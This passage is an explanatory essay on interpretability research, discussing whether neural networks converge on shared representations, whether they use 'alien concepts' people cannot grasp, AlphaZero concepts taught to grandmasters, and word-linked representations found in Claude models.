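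To compare a network that processes pictures with one that processes text, researchers give the first a set of pictures and the second their captions. Each network turns every item into a long list of numbers. The two networks' lists can't be compared directly, so researchers check whether pictures with similar lists in one network have captions with similar lists in the other. Huh and colleagues found that this match grew closer as the models became more capable.

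*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why such scores can rise with a network's size even if the networks have nothing in common. The first is width. Larger networks produce longer lists, and when the lists are long and the items few, many of the numbers will rise and fall together by chance. On one common measure, the score for two unrelated networks grows roughly in proportion to the length of the lists divided by the number of items. The second is depth. Researchers don't know which layers to compare, so they usually try every pair and report the best score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 each have 2,304, so the best score that arises by chance will usually be higher for the deeper networks.

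Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions among the pictures and repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. Any similarity that remained was due to chance. They did this many times, found the score that only about one shuffle in 20 exceeded, and counted any original score below that threshold as zero. They rescaled the higher scores so that a perfect match still counted as 1. If the threshold were 0.30, for example, a raw score of 0.40 would become 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.14.

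They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures and their captions. Measures that compare the overall arrangement of the items became much less correlated with the language model's capability. The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one such measure and from 0.89 to 0.39 for another. It stayed near 0.85 for a measure based on neighbours, which takes the ten pictures closest to a given picture in one network and the ten captions closest to its caption in the other, and counts how many match. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

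*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the other measures are global and depend on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It starts with all 1,024 items separate and repeatedly adds the shortest link between two unconnected groups, until 1,023 links connect all the items. The score is the share of links that two networks have in common. After correction by shuffling, all 204 pairs of models scored above chance, and the scores generally rose with capability. The agreement about which items are related is therefore not only local.

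You and colleagues then reduced the credit for a shared neighbour or link when the two networks gave it different lengths, and made this penalty steadily harsher:

| Credit for a shared link if the lengths differ by 10% | Agreement left among neighbours | Agreement left among links |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Less than 0.01% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The large drop in the last row reflects an extremely strict standard, under which a difference of even one per cent in length removes nearly two-thirds of a link's credit. By a rough calculation, all three rows are about what we would see if the lengths differed by around 15 per cent on average, which isn't extreme. The shrinking advantage of the more capable models as the penalty grew is more telling. Greater capability seems to increase agreement between networks on which things are alike, but much less on exactly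 how alike they are. Classifying things depends mainly on knowing which things are alike.

### Patterns that people cannot see

None of these comparisons included people. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so networks trained on them probably picked up some of our concepts. But networks can also have concepts in common that people lack.

The best-known evidence comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019). Researchers already knew that a change people can hardly see could make a network classify a photograph of a dog as a cat. Ilyas and colleagues altered a collection of photographs in this way and labelled each with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the labels looked random. They then trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. It classified well over half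 correctly, whereas guessing among the ten categories would have got a tenth right. Truly random labels would have left the network at chance, as happened with Zhang and colleagues' networks, so the faint alterations must have contained patterns that go with cats in ordinary photographs too. Different networks learn many of the same patterns, which helps explain why an alteration that fools one network often fools others.

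Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, cite such cases as a reason to doubt that larger models will automatically come to think as people do. They also expect the gap to widen as machines outperform us, since we don't know how to do what only machines can do. This second argument is weaker, because a machine can outperform people without using any concept they lack. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than anyone alive using only concepts that a schoolchild knows. Some of the ways machines outperform us may be of this kind, and in those cases there is no new concept to find.

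People can also understand things they can't see. Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that guide bees to the nectar. Biologists can't see these markings, but they can photograph them with a suitable camera and use them to explain where bees land. A pattern of pixels too faint for us to notice might have an equally simple description once somebody has measured it. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that networks use features invisible to people, but it doesn't show whether people could understand them.

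### Alien concepts

Some of the concepts that a network uses are unfamiliar to people, but people could learn them with effort and good explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "alien concepts" for concepts that affect what the network does but that people could not understand with any amount of help. If networks relied heavily on such concepts, interpretability research would be unlikely to succeed.

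Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore formulate two principles of "explanatory optimism" about intelligent systems. The strong principle is that people can understand everything important to such a system's behaviour, given enough time and aids such as external memory, and the weak one is that they can understand most of it. Both principles apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They do not argue for either principle, but call on other researchers to prove or refute them.

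They do mention an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can carry out every calculation that another can, given enough time and memory. Perhaps some minds are universal in a similar way and can understand whatever any other such mind understands. But someone can carry out every step of a network's calculation without understanding why it gave its answer.

The strong principle is also very hard to refute, because a concept that nobody has understood so far might still be understandable. The weak principle would be easier to test if researchers agreed on how to measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest using the share of the variation in a network's behaviour that people can account for.

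They think interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak principle is true. This is right if success means explaining most of what a network does, but a single explanation requires much less. The idea of an average was enough to explain why Gao and colleagues' small model fails on long nested lists, and that explanation would have been just as good if the rest of the model had used concepts that people can't share.

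### Teaching machine concepts to grandmasters

Chess offers a direct test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; a version appeared in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that people didn't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all of whom had held a world championship title of some kind.

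The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's activations. They looked for directions that had as few nonzero numbers as possible and were associated with the plans AlphaZero chose. They kept a concept only if it helped another program that lacked it solve a relevant task, and if it contained information present in AlphaZero's activations for its own games but missing from its activations for human games.

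For each remaining concept, the researchers collected positions that illustrated it. In one position, most players would capture with a rook to continue an attack on the side of the board where players usually keep their kings. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to the first rank to regroup its pieces on the other side. The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in such positions on their own, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried again with new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans.

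This is good evidence that some concepts can be new to the best human players without being alien. It is much weaker evidence for either principle of explanatory optimism. The study had only four participants, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. More importantly, the researchers had thrown out the concepts they couldn't teach to another program. If AlphaZero has alien concepts, this procedure probably discarded them. It would also have missed any concept that AlphaZero doesn't represent as a direction.

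Many of the concepts that survived combined familiar chess ideas in ways that went against traditional advice. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that how much explanation a concept needs depends on how much experience two parties share. A Chinese speaker can learn the English word "horse" from a single line in a dictionary, but someone who has never seen or heard of a horse needs a long description. Grandmasters have seen a vast number of chess positions, so they could learn a concept from a few examples that might teach a beginner nothing. So even if people can understand a concept, only a handful may ever do so.

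### New words and old ones

The grandmasters learned from examples and didn't need a name for what they learned. Chess players can discuss each other's games efficiently because they have words such as "fork" and "pin", and Hewitt and colleagues think people will need new words of this kind to discuss what AlphaZero does. A useful word has to be general enough to apply in many situations, unlike a full description of a network's calculation, but specific enough to be informative, unlike "it likes to attack".

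New words would also discourage people from assuming a machine's concept is the same as theirs. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a label that marks it as the machine's version of sentiment, because that version probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out.

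They also tested the idea by adding new words to a language model's vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent those words. One word let them control the length of the model's answers. Another stood for the model's own standard of a good answer, and they could use it in prompts to see what sort of answer meets that standard.

But the title of their paper is stronger than their argument. They concede that any concept might be describable at length in existing words. If so, our vocabulary limits how easily people can discuss and combine a machine's concepts, but doesn't prevent people from understanding them. A truly alien concept would be one that people couldn't understand even with a new word or a long description.

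Some of what language models represent corresponds to ordinary words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find these representations in Anthropic's Claude models. Across a thousand varied texts, they calculated how a small change in the activations at each layer would affect the model's chances of producing each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later in the text. Averaging over the texts picks out a general disposition to produce a word, rather than its use in one context. For any set of activations, the method gives a short list of words the model is disposed to produce.

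When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted to five. But the words the method found in its middle layers included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the answer. In other cases, the method showed that a model had detected a bug in some code or identified what a protein does from its sequence alone.

These representations also affect what the models do. The researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. When they removed the word-related representations that the training had added, most of the improvement disappeared. In another test, they suppressed such representations more generally, and the model could still write fluently and make sense of its input but struggled with more complex reasoning.

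So at least some of the reasoning in these models seems to use concepts that people have words for. That supports explanatory optimism more directly than similarity between networks does. But a method that looks for representations connected with words can't discover a concept that has no word. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that researchers' assumptions enter every stage of interpretability work, and this method assumes that the concepts it looks for have words. Gurnee and colleagues also report that most of the features in these models lie outside the part that their method describes. Even within that part, a representation that makes a model likely to say "panic" may differ from what people mean by panic, just as the sentiment neuron may differ from sentiment.

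People may still be able to understand the features outside that part. English speakers say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball", but few of them could state the rule. Linguists described it by studying what people say. Researchers may similarly be able to describe features that a model has no tendency to put into words. They would have to try this one feature at a time, much as Schut and colleagues did with chess concepts, but they would also have to include the features that are hard to teach, which Schut and colleagues discarded first.
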